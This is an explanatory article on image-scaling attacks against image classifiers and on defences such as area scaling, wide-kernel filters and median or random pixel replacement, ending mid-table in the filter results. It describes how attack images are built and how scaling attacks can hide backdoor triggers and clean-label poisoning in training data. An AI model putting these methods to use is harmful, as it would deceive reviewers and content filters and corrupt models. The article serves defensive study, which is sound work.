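# Defences against image-scaling attacks and how well they hold up

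## How image-scaling attacks work and what a defence must stop

An image-scaling attack alters a digital image so that it looks ordinary at full size but turns into a different picture when software shrinks it. The attack matters chiefly for machine learning. A neural network that classifies photographs usually accepts images of one fixed size, often 224×224 pixels, while cameras and websites supply much larger ones, so a program shrinks each image before the network receives it. A person who checks the image looks at the large version, so an attacker can make an image that the person sees as a sheep but that reaches the network as a picture of a wolf.

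Xiao, Li and colleagues (2017) first described the attack in *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, using a wolf and a sheep as their example. In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) automated the attack and tested it on commercial image-recognition services. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020) gave a general account of the cause in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, tracing the attack to the way scaling algorithms choose pixels.

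An image-scaling attack involves three images. The source image S is a large, harmless picture. The target image T is the small picture that the attacker wants the model to receive. The attack image A is an altered copy of S that turns into T when a program scales it down.

### Why shrinking an image skips most of it

Consider a single row of n pixels that has to become a row of n′ pixels. The scaling ratio β is n divided by n′. A scaling algorithm computes each new pixel as a weighted sum of a few neighbouring old ones. The set of weights is the algorithm's kernel, a small window that slides along the row, and the kernel width σ is the number of old pixels that the window covers along one axis. For output pixel number p the algorithm centres the window at position p·β, multiplies each old pixel s(u) under it by the weight at that place, and adds up the results:

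d(p) = Σ w(p·β − u) · s(u), summed over all old pixels u

The window then moves by β and the algorithm repeats the sum. In nearest-neighbour scaling, the window covers one pixel with a weight of 1, so the algorithm copies one pixel per step. Plain bilinear scaling uses a triangular window that covers two pixels, and bicubic scaling uses a window that covers four, though some libraries widen these windows as the ratio grows.

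The attack exploits the gaps left when the step β is larger than the window σ. The window then skips some pixels, and the skipped pixels have no effect on the output. Quiring and colleagues illustrate this with a row of nine pixels and a bilinear kernel. The window first falls halfway between the third and fourth pixels and weights them equally, then falls on the seventh and uses only that pixel. The other six could have any value without changing the output. The pixels that the algorithm reads are called sampled pixels.

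An image has two axes, so the shares multiply. The share r of pixels that the algorithm uses obeys the bound

r ≤ (σₕ · σᵥ) / (βₕ · βᵥ)

with one ratio and one kernel width for the horizontal and one for the vertical direction. For a square image that shrinks equally both ways this is (σ/β)². The right-hand side can exceed one, which means that neighbouring windows overlap and the algorithm uses some pixels more than once. Some values, capped at 100%:

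| Scaling ratio β | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 6.25% | 25% | 100% |
| 8 | 1.6% | 6.25% | 25% |
| 10 | 1% | 4% | 16% |

The attacker controls only one of the two numbers in the bound, the scaling ratio β, which rises with the size of the source image. The share of sampled pixels falls with the square of β. The other number, the kernel width σ, is set by the library's code, which the attacker normally cannot change. Quiring and colleagues show the effects of both by hiding a cat in another picture. With σ = 1 and β = 4, the cat is invisible at full size, but lowering β to 1.3 makes the attack image a visible mix of both pictures. With β held at 4, the cat shows through when the kernel is two pixels wide, and at four pixels the attacker has to alter every pixel in the image.

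Image-scaling attacks exploit aliasing, the effect that produces moiré patterns in photographs of striped shirts. An image is a mixture of waves, with low frequencies for broad areas of light and dark and high frequencies for fine detail. Under the Nyquist–Shannon theorem, recovering a signal from samples requires a sampling rate at least twice the signal's highest frequency. Below that rate, different signals can pass through exactly the same sample points, and the reconstruction may look nothing like the original. The kernel is supposed to smooth away the high frequencies before the algorithm samples, but it does this badly when it is narrower than the step between samples. Quiring and colleagues therefore describe the attack as targeted aliasing, in which the attacker adds a high-frequency signal that lines up with the sampling points.

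### The attack as an optimisation problem

An attacker has two goals. The attack image must match the target after scaling, so that the model receives what the attacker chose. It must also look like the source before scaling, so that a person who inspects it notices nothing. Either goal is trivial on its own, since pasting the target over the source achieves the first and leaving the source unchanged achieves the second.

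Xiao and colleagues combined the two in 2019 as a constrained optimisation. If Δ is the change to the source, so that A = S + Δ, the attacker solves

minimise ‖Δ‖₂² subject to ‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ ε

while every pixel value stays between 0 and 255. The quantity to minimise is the sum of the squared changes over all pixels, which stands in for visibility. The constraint limits the largest error in any single output pixel to ε. A small ε gives a faithful target, and a larger one leaves the attacker more room. In their 2020 experiments Quiring and colleagues began at ε = 1 and raised it step by step, up to 50, when the solver found no solution. A single awkward row or column would otherwise have sunk the whole attack.

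Computing an attack image is easy because scaling is linear, meaning each output pixel is a fixed weighted sum of input pixels. The common libraries shrink an image horizontally and then vertically, which amounts to multiplying it by two matrices, scale(A) = L · A · R. The entries of L and R depend only on the algorithm and the two sizes, so an attacker can compute them once and reuse them for every image with the same algorithm and sizes. Finding the attack image is then a quadratic programme, which standard solvers can handle.

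In practice, the attack works backwards through the two scaling steps, horizontal and then vertical. The attacker first shrinks the source only horizontally and finds the smallest change that makes this half-shrunk image turn into the target when shrunk vertically. This gives an intermediate image, A′. The attacker then looks for the smallest change to the full-size source that makes it shrink horizontally to A′. Within each step, the attacker can treat every column or row, and every colour channel, as a separate small problem.

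In the optimal solution, a pixel with zero weight keeps its original value, because changing it would alter the source image further without affecting the output. Suppose that the kernels do not overlap, that ε is zero and that no pixel runs into the limits of its range. To shift an output pixel by c, the attacker then does best to change each pixel under the kernel in proportion to its weight, by c·wᵢ / Σwⱼ². For nearest-neighbour scaling this means changing one pixel by c. For bilinear scaling with four equally weighted pixels, two along each axis, it means changing all four by c, since their changes must add up to 4c to move the average by c. A wider kernel therefore forces the attacker to alter more pixels, each by as much as before.

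An attacker can target bilinear scaling without a solver. Lohn (2020), in *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, copied each pixel of the hidden image into the four pixels of the big image that the algorithm reads to compute it. He paired 1,000 random photographs from ImageNet, a large public image collection, so that each served once as the big image, at 2000×2000 pixels, and once as the hidden one, at 299×299. At these sizes, the attack overwrites about 9% of the big image. After scaling, the top prediction of Inception V3, a classifier that takes 299×299 images, was correct for the hidden photograph in 86.6% of cases, compared with 86.9% on clean images. It matched the big photograph in 0.2% of cases, about the rate expected by chance.

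### A worked example: grey that turns black

For example, a program might use nearest-neighbour scaling to shrink a uniform grey image from 896×896 pixels to 224×224. Every pixel in the original has the value 200 on the scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The ratio β is 4 and the kernel width is 1, so the program reads one pixel in 16, or 50,176 of 802,816. These could be the pixels whose row and column numbers, counted from zero, are both multiples of four.

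The attacker sets those 50,176 pixels to 0 and leaves the other 752,640 at 200. At full size, the picture is still light grey, with a fine, regular grid of black dots. After scaling, it is solid black because the program copied only the dots.

The dots repeat 224 times across the width of the image, but a row of 224 samples can represent at most 112 repetitions, so aliasing occurs. Every sample lands on a dot, and the alternating pattern comes out as a constant. To hide a photograph instead of the black square, the attacker gives each of the same 50,176 pixels the value of the corresponding pixel in the target.

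In the first paper on image-scaling attacks, published in 2017, Xiao and colleagues pointed out that nearest-neighbour scaling from 4×4 to 2×2 pixels uses only a quarter of the input. They called the other three quarters "camouflaging regions", where the attacker can draw what a person is meant to see. In their example, the pixels kept by the scaler were fixed to form a wolf, and the pixels around them were filled in to show sheep. The picture was three times as long as the model's input along one axis and the same length along the other, so a modest ratio in one direction was enough for a demonstration.

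### What the attacker has to know

The attacker needs to know the scaling algorithm and the output size, because they determine which pixels the program samples. A mistake in either ruins the attack. In the grey example, the dots lie in columns 0, 4, 8 and so on. Libraries differ in where they place the kernel. TensorFlow uses p·β, as above, whereas the image library Pillow uses (p + 0.5)·β, which gives columns 2, 6, 10 and so on. With Pillow's formula, the program misses every dot and outputs the original grey.

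Lohn measured how sharply the attack depends on the size to which the image is scaled. He took attack images built for 299×299 and gave them to VGG16, a classifier that takes 224×224 images. VGG16 never identified the hidden photograph as its first choice, but its first-choice accuracy on the big photograph fell from 71.3% to 34.3% because stray pixels of the hidden picture got into the scaled image. An attacker who expects several models can prepare for each by hiding pictures at different scales. Lohn hid two in one file, which shows a sloth at full size, a shark at 299×299 and a boat at 224×224.

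An attacker can easily find out a model's input size and scaling algorithm. Xiao and colleagues looked at nine popular networks in 2019 and found only five input sizes, with 224×224 shared by VGG16, VGG19, ResNet and GoogleNet. The major frameworks offer about five scaling algorithms, and most developers keep the default. An attacker without inside knowledge can therefore send test images made for different combinations of size and algorithm and see which one works. Xiao and colleagues did this successfully against the cloud services of Microsoft Azure, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent. Baidu's service labelled one of their sheep images "Grey Wolf" with a score of 0.94.

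An attacker who chooses the size of the source image can sometimes make other scaling algorithms behave like nearest-neighbour. Quiring and colleagues noticed in 2020 that TensorFlow's bilinear and bicubic scaling become equivalent to nearest-neighbour when the ratio β is a whole number, and that the same happens in the image library OpenCV when β is an odd whole number. At those ratios the window is always centred on a pixel and the standard kernels give every neighbouring pixel a weight of zero, so the attacker needs to alter far fewer pixels.

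The attacker needs to know nothing about the model except its input size. An adversarial example, by contrast, is an input with a small perturbation, computed against a model to make it answer wrongly, so it depends on a weakness in the model. In a scaling attack the model may work perfectly, since it receives a clean picture of a wolf and correctly answers "wolf". Making the model robust against adversarial examples would therefore not stop the attack. The attack's independence from the model also helps the defender, because scaling is a short, fully specified computation, and anyone who runs it knows exactly which pixels an attacker would have to change.

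### Misclassification and concealed poisoning

At test time, when a finished model is in use, the attack makes the model misclassify an image in whatever way the attacker wants. Lohn gives content filtering as an example. Dissidents could post a picture that people recognise as contentious while an automated censor receives a harmless one. An attacker could also show a reviewer a harmless picture while the machine processes a malicious one.

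The other use of image-scaling attacks is at training time, to hide data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the images a model learns from. In a common form of poisoning, the attacker adds a backdoor trigger, a small pattern such as a black square, to some of the training images and labels them all with one chosen class. The model learns to predict that class whenever the pattern appears, and behaves normally otherwise. However, anyone who looks through the training images can see the pattern. Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, proposed hiding the trigger with a scaling attack, so that it appears only in the shrunken copy the model learns from.

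They describe two situations in which a scaling attack can hide a backdoor trigger. If a company outsources training to the attacker, the attacker controls the data and the model and doesn't need to hide the trigger there, so the scaling attack hides it in images submitted later. If the attacker is an insider who can access the training data but not the training process, the scaling attack hides the trigger in that data. The second situation suits physical triggers, because once the model has learned the pattern from images that looked clean, a sticker on a road sign can activate the backdoor without another scaling attack.

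Quiring and Rieck also consider clean-label poisoning, in which the labels stay correct. The attacker wants a particular image Z, such as a photo of a dog, to be classified as a cat. The attacker blends a faint copy of Z into several cat pictures X, using X′ = α·Z + (1 − α)·X with α around 0.3, and leaves them labelled as cats. In the ordinary version of this attack, a careful viewer can see the faint dog. An image-scaling attack hides it by using X as the source image and X′ as the target, so the full-size picture shows only the cat.

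### What a defence can aim at

Defences either prevent an attack or detect it. Prevention makes the attack fail without revealing whether there was one, for example by scaling the image in a way that ignores planted pixels. Detection flags the image as an attack. Quiring and colleagues (2020) preferred prevention because a system that only detects attacks must still decide what to do with the rejected inputs. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) argue for using both in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*. Prevention alone leaves the owner of a poisoned image collection unaware of the tampering, and detection can help find the culprit. A one-time check may also suit a real-time system that cannot tolerate slower scaling, or a proprietary one whose components nobody is allowed to change.

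How much a test of a defence shows depends on the attacker it assumes. A static attacker uses the standard attack, while an adaptive attacker knows the defence and changes the attack to get past it. In the 2020 study, both attackers know the scaling algorithm and the target size and can freely choose the source and target images, so they differ only in what they know about the defence. This difference matters because a defence may respond to a side effect of the standard attack that an adaptive attacker could remove. The adaptive attacker has a harder task, though, because it must evade the defence while still meeting the attack's two original goals.

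Attacks also differ in how much of the scaled image they change. A global modification replaces the whole scaled image with an unrelated picture. In a local modification, the target is the normally scaled source except for a small area, typically a backdoor trigger. One trigger in the 2023 study is a black box covering 225 of the scaled image's 50,176 pixels, less than half a per cent. With so small a change, a method that compares two whole images will find them almost identical. Quiring and colleagues add an intermediate case, the overlay, which blends the target into the scaled source at 30% opacity, much as in clean-label poisoning.

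A prevention defence can succeed by stopping the scaled image from matching the target, so that the model does not receive what the attacker intended. It can also succeed by forcing the attacker to make the target plainly visible at full size, where a person can spot it. This second kind of success is useful even though nobody inspects most of the images that pass through an automated system. If nobody looks at the images, a scaling attack has little advantage over submitting the target image openly.

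### How studies measure success

To test the first goal, Quiring and colleagues' 2020 study ran the target image and the scaled attack image through the classifier VGG19, took the five most likely classes for each, and counted the attack as a success if there was a match between the two lists. They used the top five because small differences in scaling can change a model's top prediction. This test is lenient towards the attacker, so reducing the success rate to zero is a meaningful result for a defence. But the test misses some kinds of damage. In Lohn's experiment with the wrong input size, the hidden picture almost never came through, so the attack would have counted as a failure, yet the model lost half of its accuracy on the original picture. A fair test of a prevention method must also check whether the method restores the original prediction.

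The attack's second goal is to go unnoticed by people, which can be tested directly by asking them. The 2020 study showed 36 participants three attack images from each of five ranges of scaling ratio between 2 and 10. For each image, they could tick one or more of three classes: the source's, the hidden target's, and an unrelated one. The attack counted as a success only if a participant ticked the source's class alone. Against the vulnerable algorithms in OpenCV and TensorFlow, most attack images with a ratio above 5 went unnoticed, which fits the bound on the share of sampled pixels.

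User studies are slow, so most comparisons rely on a formula. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, compares two images pixel by pixel and gives a score in decibels:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀ (255² / MSE)

Here MSE is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences over all pixels. A higher score means a closer match. Quiring and colleagues regard a score above 25 dB as a strong match between the source and attack images, and count the attack as a failure below 15 dB. They call the 15 dB threshold conservative, and do not count an attack that scores between the two thresholds as a failure.

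In the grey example, one pixel in 16 changes by 200, so the mean squared error is 200²/16 = 2,500 and the PSNR is about 14.2 dB. The attack just fails the 2020 study's 15 dB standard. Each doubling of the ratio adds 6 dB, so the same attack passes 15 dB at a ratio of 5 but reaches 25 dB only at about 14. Turning light grey into pure black is an extreme change, and if the attacker's target is a darker grey of 150 instead, the PSNR at β = 4 is already 26.2 dB. The visibility of an attack therefore depends on how much the source and target differ as well as on the ratio, so it matters that a study lets the attacker choose the pair.

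PSNR adds up the size of the changes but ignores their arrangement, so a faint but legible outline can get the same score as meaningless noise. The structural similarity index, SSIM, is designed to match human judgement more closely by comparing the local brightness, contrast and structure of two images. The 2020 study also compared images by matching their distinctive features, found the same trends as with PSNR, and kept PSNR as the simpler measure.

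Detectors need to be measured differently. Most of them compute a score for each image and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. In 2023 Quiring and colleagues used half of their images to set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones, then measured accuracy on the other half. They had 585 attack images and 585 harmless ones for each scaling algorithm, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be 50% accurate, as would random guessing.

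## Scaling algorithms that use every pixel

An attacker can hide a picture in the sampled pixels only because the scaling algorithm skips the rest, so the most direct remedy is to use an algorithm that uses every pixel. In 2020, Quiring and colleagues set out the requirements for an ideal algorithm of this kind.

A scaling algorithm that resists these attacks must read every pixel of the large image at least once. Its kernel width σ must therefore be at least β, the step between output pixels. Any fixed σ is too small for a large enough image, so the algorithm has to widen its kernel as the scaling ratio grows. Then (σ/β)², the bound on the share of sampled pixels, never drops below one, and the attacker gains nothing from using a larger image.

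The ideal algorithm must also weight all the pixels under the kernel equally. Most kernels taper towards their edges, so a kernel that is only just wide enough to cover every pixel gives the outermost ones almost no weight, which helps the defender little more than skipping them. Overlapping windows add further protection because each pixel then affects several output pixels, and an attacker who changes it to alter one also alters the others.

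### Area scaling

Area scaling is the simplest way to meet both requirements. Each output pixel is the average of the block of pixels it replaces, so the kernel width equals β. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021), in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, write the kernel as a β×β grid with every entry equal to 1/β². Averaging is also a low-pass filter, so it weakens the high-frequency signal that the attack depends on.

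In the grey example, where one pixel in every 4×4 block is black, area scaling returns (15 · 200 + 0)/16 = 187.5 for every block, a slightly darker grey instead of solid black. To get black, the attacker needs an average of 0 in every block. Pixel values can't go below 0, so all 16 pixels must be black, which makes the whole attack image black and leaves nothing hidden.

A milder target also requires heavy distortion. For a grey of 150, the attacker can subtract 50 from every pixel, which gives a PSNR of 14.2 dB, or set four pixels in each block to black and leave the other twelve unchanged, which gives 8.1 dB. With nearest-neighbour scaling, the same target gave 26.2 dB.

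The arithmetic behind this holds for any picture. To shift the average of a block of N pixels by c, the attacker needs changes δ₁ to δ_N whose mean is c. The mean of the squares is never smaller than the square of the mean, so (1/N) · Σδᵢ² ≥ c². Averaging over all blocks gives

MSE(A, S) ≥ MSE(T, area(S))

for an attack that hits its target exactly. In words, the attack image cannot be closer to the source, as PSNR measures it, than the target is to the normally shrunken source. The scaling ratio does not appear in the inequality, so a larger source image does not make the attack any less visible.

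The same reasoning applies to local modifications. If the attacker wants a small black box to appear in the scaled image as a backdoor trigger, every pixel in the corresponding blocks of the original has to be black, so the box is plainly visible there too.

### Kernel widths in the common libraries

Quiring and colleagues read the source code of three libraries to see which algorithms come close to the ideal: OpenCV 4.1, Pillow 6.0 and version 1.14 of TensorFlow's image module. They found these kernel widths:

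| Algorithm | OpenCV | TensorFlow | Pillow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 2 | 2β |
| Bicubic | 4 | 4 | 4β |
| Lanczos | 8 | not offered | 6β |
| Area | β | β | β |

Lanczos is a sharper filter with a wider kernel. The table shows that an algorithm's name does not reliably indicate its safety. At a ratio of 10, OpenCV's bilinear scaling reads at most 4% of the pixels, while Pillow's reads all of them.

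Pillow's bilinear and bicubic filters originally used a fixed 2×2 or 4×4 pixels. According to the release notes for Pillow 2.7.0, the developers replaced them because shrunken images looked poor, so resistance to scaling attacks was a by-product. In the same notes, they suggest that users who were content with the old quality switch to nearest-neighbour for a large gain in speed. That would be bad advice where attackers may supply the images, since nearest-neighbour is the only algorithm in Pillow that still skips pixels.

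Pillow's wide kernels weight pixels unequally. At β = 4, the bilinear kernel covers eight pixels along an axis, with weights rising from 3% at each end to 22% in the middle. The overlap between windows compensates for this, because a pixel at the edge of one window lies nearer the middle of the next. Away from the image borders, the weights that a pixel receives from all windows add up to the same total for every pixel. Pillow's bilinear filter therefore also reduces the grid of black dots in the grey example to 187.5. Since the weights are also never negative, the inequality for area scaling also holds for this filter away from the borders.

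An attacker can reduce bilinear and bicubic filters to nearest-neighbour in OpenCV and TensorFlow by choosing a whole-number ratio, but not in Pillow. Quiring and colleagues did not observe this effect in Pillow, because its kernel stretches with the ratio and the neighbouring pixels keep their weight.

### Attacks on Pillow's wide kernels

A static attacker can still force Pillow to output the target. In the 2020 experiments, the standard attack did this against Pillow's bicubic filter, as it did elsewhere, and in 87% of cases against the bilinear filter, where the solver could not find a solution for every pair of images. But the attack failed to hide the target in the attack image. In the user study, participants always noticed the target in images made for both filters and could name what it showed.

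The target had shown through because the attacker altered so many pixels, so Quiring and colleagues limited the alterations in the adaptive attack. They let the solver change two pixels freely, as in the successful attacks on OpenCV and TensorFlow, and every other pixel by at most 10 levels. They ran the attack on 120 pairs of images for each filter, with scaling ratios between 4 and 5.

The attack failed in every bilinear case and succeeded for one bicubic pair (0.83%), where the target was plainly visible. In most cases no solution existed, and several columns of the source stayed unchanged.

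The grey example shows why the solver fails. With Pillow's bilinear filter at β = 4 along one axis, if the two free pixels are the middle ones of each window, they carry half of the total weight, counting overlaps. If the attacker turns all of them black and darkens the rest by 10, the output falls from 200 to 95, which is still far from black.

This experiment tested one way of adapting the attack, over one range of scaling ratios. A cleverer attacker might divide the changes differently, but for the bilinear filter the inequality limits every such scheme. A larger ratio would not help the attacker either, because the kernel grows with it. The simple proof does not apply to the bicubic filter, which has some negative weights, so the evidence for its safety comes more from the experiment.

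### Attacks on area scaling

The standard attack does not work on area scaling because it relies on rows and columns being scaled separately, while area scaling processes whole rectangular blocks at once. Quiring and colleagues therefore designed two new attacks that treat each block as a separate small problem.

One attack minimises the total change (the L1 norm) needed to move the block's average to the attacker's target value. The solver spread this change evenly over the block. Minimising the sum of squared changes, as the original attack does, gave equivalent results.

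The other attack changes as few pixels as possible; that is, it minimises the L0 norm. The attacker sets pixels one by one to 255 to raise the average, or to 0 to lower it, and gives the last pixel whatever value makes the average exact.

Both attacks produced the target every time, because an attacker who can change every pixel can give any block any average. Both also ruined the source image every time. The mean PSNR between source and attack image was 8.6 dB for the L1 attack and 6.7 dB for the L0 attack, well below the study's 15 dB limit. A PSNR of 8.6 dB corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 95 levels out of 255. The L0 attack usually had to change around half of the pixels, and even the most favourable images needed 28%.

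Under the inequality, the attacker can improve only by picking a source that already resembles the target. Quiring and colleagues also tested this. For each target, they searched for the source image whose scaled version had the smallest average distance to it, and they kept the 100 best pairs. This approach restricts the attacker because the search determines what the source shows, and an arbitrary picture may look out of place where the attacker submits it.

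With these pairs the mean PSNR rose to 16 dB for the L1 attack and 12 dB for the L0 attack. The study still counts all these attacks as failures, because visual inspection showed the target in every image. On PSNR alone, the L1 attack would often not have counted as failed, since its average is just above the limit. The result is weaker than the one for random pairs, and it suggests that an attacker with a very large stock of source images could raise the PSNR further, though such an attacker would be hiding a picture behind another that already looks much like it.

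### What the defence assumes about the attacker

None of this depends on secrecy, since the adaptive attacks were built with full knowledge of the defence.

The defence assumes that the attacker cannot target a weaker scaling step. If a website first makes a nearest-neighbour thumbnail and then applies area scaling to it, the attacker can target the first step, and the second will shrink the image the attacker hid.

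Area scaling still lets the target image through, so the defence also depends on a viewer noticing the target in the large image and on that exposure harming the attacker.

Finally, the experiments cover only attacks that make a large change to the scaled image. The source and target were always different photographs, and in the main tests they also belonged to different classes. The inequality relates the change at full size to the change in the scaled image, so an attacker who needs only a faint change in the scaled image can get it with a faint change to the large one. Area scaling does not prevent this, and only ensures that the scaling step does not help the attacker hide the change.

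### Which functions smooth by default

Whether a system has this protection depends on which function its programmer called and with what settings. The defaults still differ, according to library documentation from 2025 and 2026. The relevant setting is usually called "antialias", and turning it on widens the kernel as the image shrinks.

| Function | Default method | Smooths by default? | Safer setting |
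|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCV resize | Bilinear | No | Area |
| TensorFlow tf.image.resize | Bilinear | No | Antialias on |
| Keras resize in TensorFlow | Bilinear | No | Antialias on |
| PyTorch interpolate | Nearest-neighbour | No | Area, or bilinear with antialias on |
| torchvision Resize and resize | Bilinear | Yes, since version 0.17 | Keep the default |
| Pillow thumbnail | Bicubic | Yes | Keep the default |

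OpenCV's scaling function offers several interpolation methods, according to *Geometric Image Transformations*, but has no antialias setting. OpenCV's tutorial for the version 5 pre-release lists bilinear scaling, which has a narrow kernel, as the default, but recommends area scaling for shrinking images.

TensorFlow's *tf.image.resize* and *tf.keras.ops.image.resize* also default to bilinear scaling with antialias off. With antialias on, TensorFlow scales the kernel to match the reduction in image size. The 2020 experiments tested only TensorFlow's fixed kernels, so the case for turning antialias on rests on its similarity to Pillow's method.

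A small example in TensorFlow's documentation, which shrinks five rows to three, also shows that the kernel's position has changed since the 2020 review. The numbers match a kernel centred at (p + 0.5)·β − 0.5, as in OpenCV, whereas the older TensorFlow code used p·β. With the new formula, unsmoothed bilinear scaling becomes nearest-neighbour scaling only at odd whole-number ratios instead of at all whole-number ratios, but attackers can still choose an odd ratio.

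PyTorch's image library, torchvision, can resize either Pillow images or tensors, the numerical arrays that PyTorch computes with. Pillow images always get the wide kernel in bilinear and bicubic mode. Tensors did not previously get it by default, and an older page, PyTorch's *torchvision.transforms.functional.resize*, warned that this mismatch could significantly change a network's performance. Since version 0.17, antialias has been on by default for both, as PyTorch's *Resize* and PyTorch's *resize* state. The setting has no effect in nearest-neighbour mode.

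A programmer who skips torchvision and calls PyTorch's lower-level *torch.nn.functional.interpolate* gets the weakest combination of defaults, nearest-neighbour scaling with no antialiasing. Changing the mode to bilinear is not enough, because antialiasing stays off until the programmer turns it on. The result matches Pillow's when both settings are changed and the alignment option is left at its default.

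In Pillow, protection depends on the filter. Pillow's *Concepts* describes nearest-neighbour as picking one pixel and ignoring all others, while the bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos filters use every pixel that may contribute. Pillow calls area scaling BOX. In version 6.0, calling Pillow's resize function directly without naming a filter used nearest-neighbour, so it is safer to name one.

Gao and colleagues state that the default scaling algorithm in common machine-learning frameworks is not robust. This is true of TensorFlow and frameworks built on OpenCV, but not of PyTorch. According to the 2020 review, PyTorch scaled images through Pillow and used the bilinear filter by default, so programs that scaled images this way already had a wide kernel.

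### Time, blur and leftover traces

Reading every pixel slows scaling down. In the grey example, area scaling reads 16 times as many pixels as nearest-neighbour. Quiring and colleagues timed several methods on 2,000 images and found area scaling notably slower than nearest-neighbour. They consider the delay minor for a system that trains a large neural network, but possibly too long for one that must respond in real time.

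Equal weighting can also blur an image and remove structure that a model needs to recognise objects. In Pillow's ratings, BOX gets one star for quality when shrinking, bicubic three and Lanczos four, while for speed BOX gets four, bicubic two and Lanczos one. An owner who finds area scaling too coarse can use Pillow's bicubic filter instead, which still reads every pixel but weights them unevenly and runs more slowly.

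For a model already in use, switching to a new scaling algorithm may be a greater burden than running it. Gao and colleagues note that the new algorithm may require different libraries, that the model may become less accurate on images scaled in an unfamiliar way, and that the owner may have to retrain it. These difficulties favour an add-on that leaves the existing algorithm in place, but Gao and colleagues still recommend scaling algorithms that are robust by design.

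Robust scaling also leaves traces of the attack in the image. Area scaling, for example, dilutes the planted pixels but does not remove them. In an image prepared for nearest-neighbour scaling at β = 4, one pixel in each block of 16 belongs to the target, so the target makes up about 6% of the scaled image. In an image prepared for bilinear scaling, with four planted pixels per block, it makes up 25%. At β = 8 these shares fall to about 1.6% and 6%.

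Quiring and colleagues found that the remnants were too weak to make the model predict the attacker's class, but sometimes made it predict another wrong class because they act as noise on the original picture. An attacker who only wants to cause errors can therefore still sometimes succeed with an image that looks normal at full size. To recover the original prediction, a defence has to replace the planted pixels before scaling, as median and random filters do.

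## Replacing the sampled pixels: median and random filters

A defender who has to keep a vulnerable scaling algorithm can leave it unchanged and clean the image before scaling it. Blanking the sampled pixels would stop any attack but leave the algorithm with nothing to scale, so in 2020 Quiring and colleagues proposed replacing each sampled pixel with a value taken from the pixels around it.

Quiring and colleagues chose two simple rules for filling in missing pixels, a median and a random pick, because it is easy to count how many pixels an attacker would have to change to defeat them. They decided against more refined methods, such as those that use wavelets, which produce excellent pictures but whose behaviour is hard to predict when an attacker tries to mislead them.

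### The selective median filter

The median of a set of numbers is the middle one after sorting, so a few extreme values barely change it. The median of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 is 3, and it stays 3 if the 5 becomes 5,000.

The filter first lists the pixels that the scaling algorithm samples. These depend on the kernel's width and the library's formula for placing the kernel. Gao and colleagues find them using only the two scaling matrices, L and R. Their method sets every pixel of the small image to one, solves backwards for the large image, and marks each nonzero pixel in the result.

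The filter then draws a window of 2β×2β pixels around each sampled pixel. With nearest-neighbour scaling, the sampled pixels lie β apart, so each window shares half of its pixels with the next one along. The filter ignores every sampled pixel in the window, including the one at the centre, because an attacker may have altered them all. It replaces the centre pixel with the median of the rest. Once it has done this for every sampled pixel, the ordinary scaling algorithm runs.

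In the grey example, with β = 4, each 8×8 window holds 64 pixels. One pixel in 16 is sampled, so each window contains four sampled pixels, including the centre. Excluding these leaves 60 pixels, all with the value 200, so their median is also 200. The filter replaces every black dot with the surrounding grey, and the scaled image has a value of exactly 200, compared with 187.5 under area scaling.

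To get black through the filter, the attacker also has to change the neighbours. If 29 of the 60 neighbours are black, the median is still 200, because more than half of the values are 200. If 31 are black, the median falls to 0. The attacker therefore has to alter about 30 pixels in a window where one was enough before.

The choice of the median matters because a minimum filter, which keeps the darkest value in each window, can bring out the hidden picture in an attack image instead of removing it. *Decamouflage* (2020), a paper on detecting scaling attacks, reports this effect with a minimum filter but not with a median filter.

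The filter relies on pixels that the scaling algorithm skips, and a wider kernel skips fewer. At β = 6, a window holds 144 pixels. Excluding the sampled pixels leaves 140 with nearest-neighbour scaling, but only 80 with OpenCV's bicubic kernel, which is four pixels wide and samples 64. The number of pixels an attacker has to alter in addition to the sampled ones drops from about 70 to about 40. At β = 4, the bicubic kernel samples every pixel in the image, so the exclusions would leave none in the window, though an attack at such a ratio is hard to hide anyway.

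### The selective random filter and the running costs

The selective random filter uses the same windows and excludes the same pixels, but it picks one of the remaining pixels at random and copies it into the centre. In the grey example every remaining pixel is 200, so the result is as good as the median filter's. But in a photograph the chosen pixel can come from up to β pixels away in either direction, perhaps from the far side of an edge, which makes the scaled image grainy.

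Quiring and colleagues proposed the random filter because it needs little computation. If P is the set of sampled pixels and |P| their number, the median filter's work grows as |P|·βₕ·βᵥ, since it processes a whole window for each sampled pixel. The random filter's work grows only as |P|. For the grey image, the median filter processes 50,176 windows of 60 values, about three million values, while the random filter makes 50,176 picks. If the source image doubles in height and width and the output size stays the same, the median filter's work quadruples, while the random filter's does not increase.

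They timed both filters together with nearest-neighbour scaling, on the same 2,000 images as area scaling. Both were notably slower than nearest-neighbour scaling alone, but still almost ten times faster than one pass through the VGG19 classifier. This comparison makes the added delay look somewhat small, because VGG19 is a large network and the test machine had a server processor. A smaller network, or one that runs on a graphics card, would finish sooner, so the filter would take up a larger share of the total time.

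### Results against the standard attack

For the static test, Quiring and colleagues reused the attack images from their main experiment, in which they paired ImageNet photographs at random and scaled them for VGG19. They kept only the images that had met both of the attacker's goals against a scaling algorithm. The test covered nearest-neighbour scaling in all three libraries and bilinear and bicubic scaling in OpenCV and TensorFlow.

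With either filter in place, no attack image made VGG19 predict the target's class. The filtered images also moved closer to the source, with PSNR values above 25 dB. The study then checked whether the filters restored the model's prediction for the source, which area scaling does less well. It also ran the filters on unmodified photographs, because they overwrite pixels whether or not an attack has changed them.

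| Scaling algorithm | Median: source's prediction restored | Median: harmless image's prediction kept | Random: source's prediction restored | Random: harmless image's prediction kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCV nearest-neighbour | 99.6% | 99.0% | 89.3% | 89.1% |
| OpenCV bilinear | 100% | 99.4% | 97.7% | 98.0% |
| OpenCV bicubic | 100% | 99.2% | 91.4% | 93.4% |
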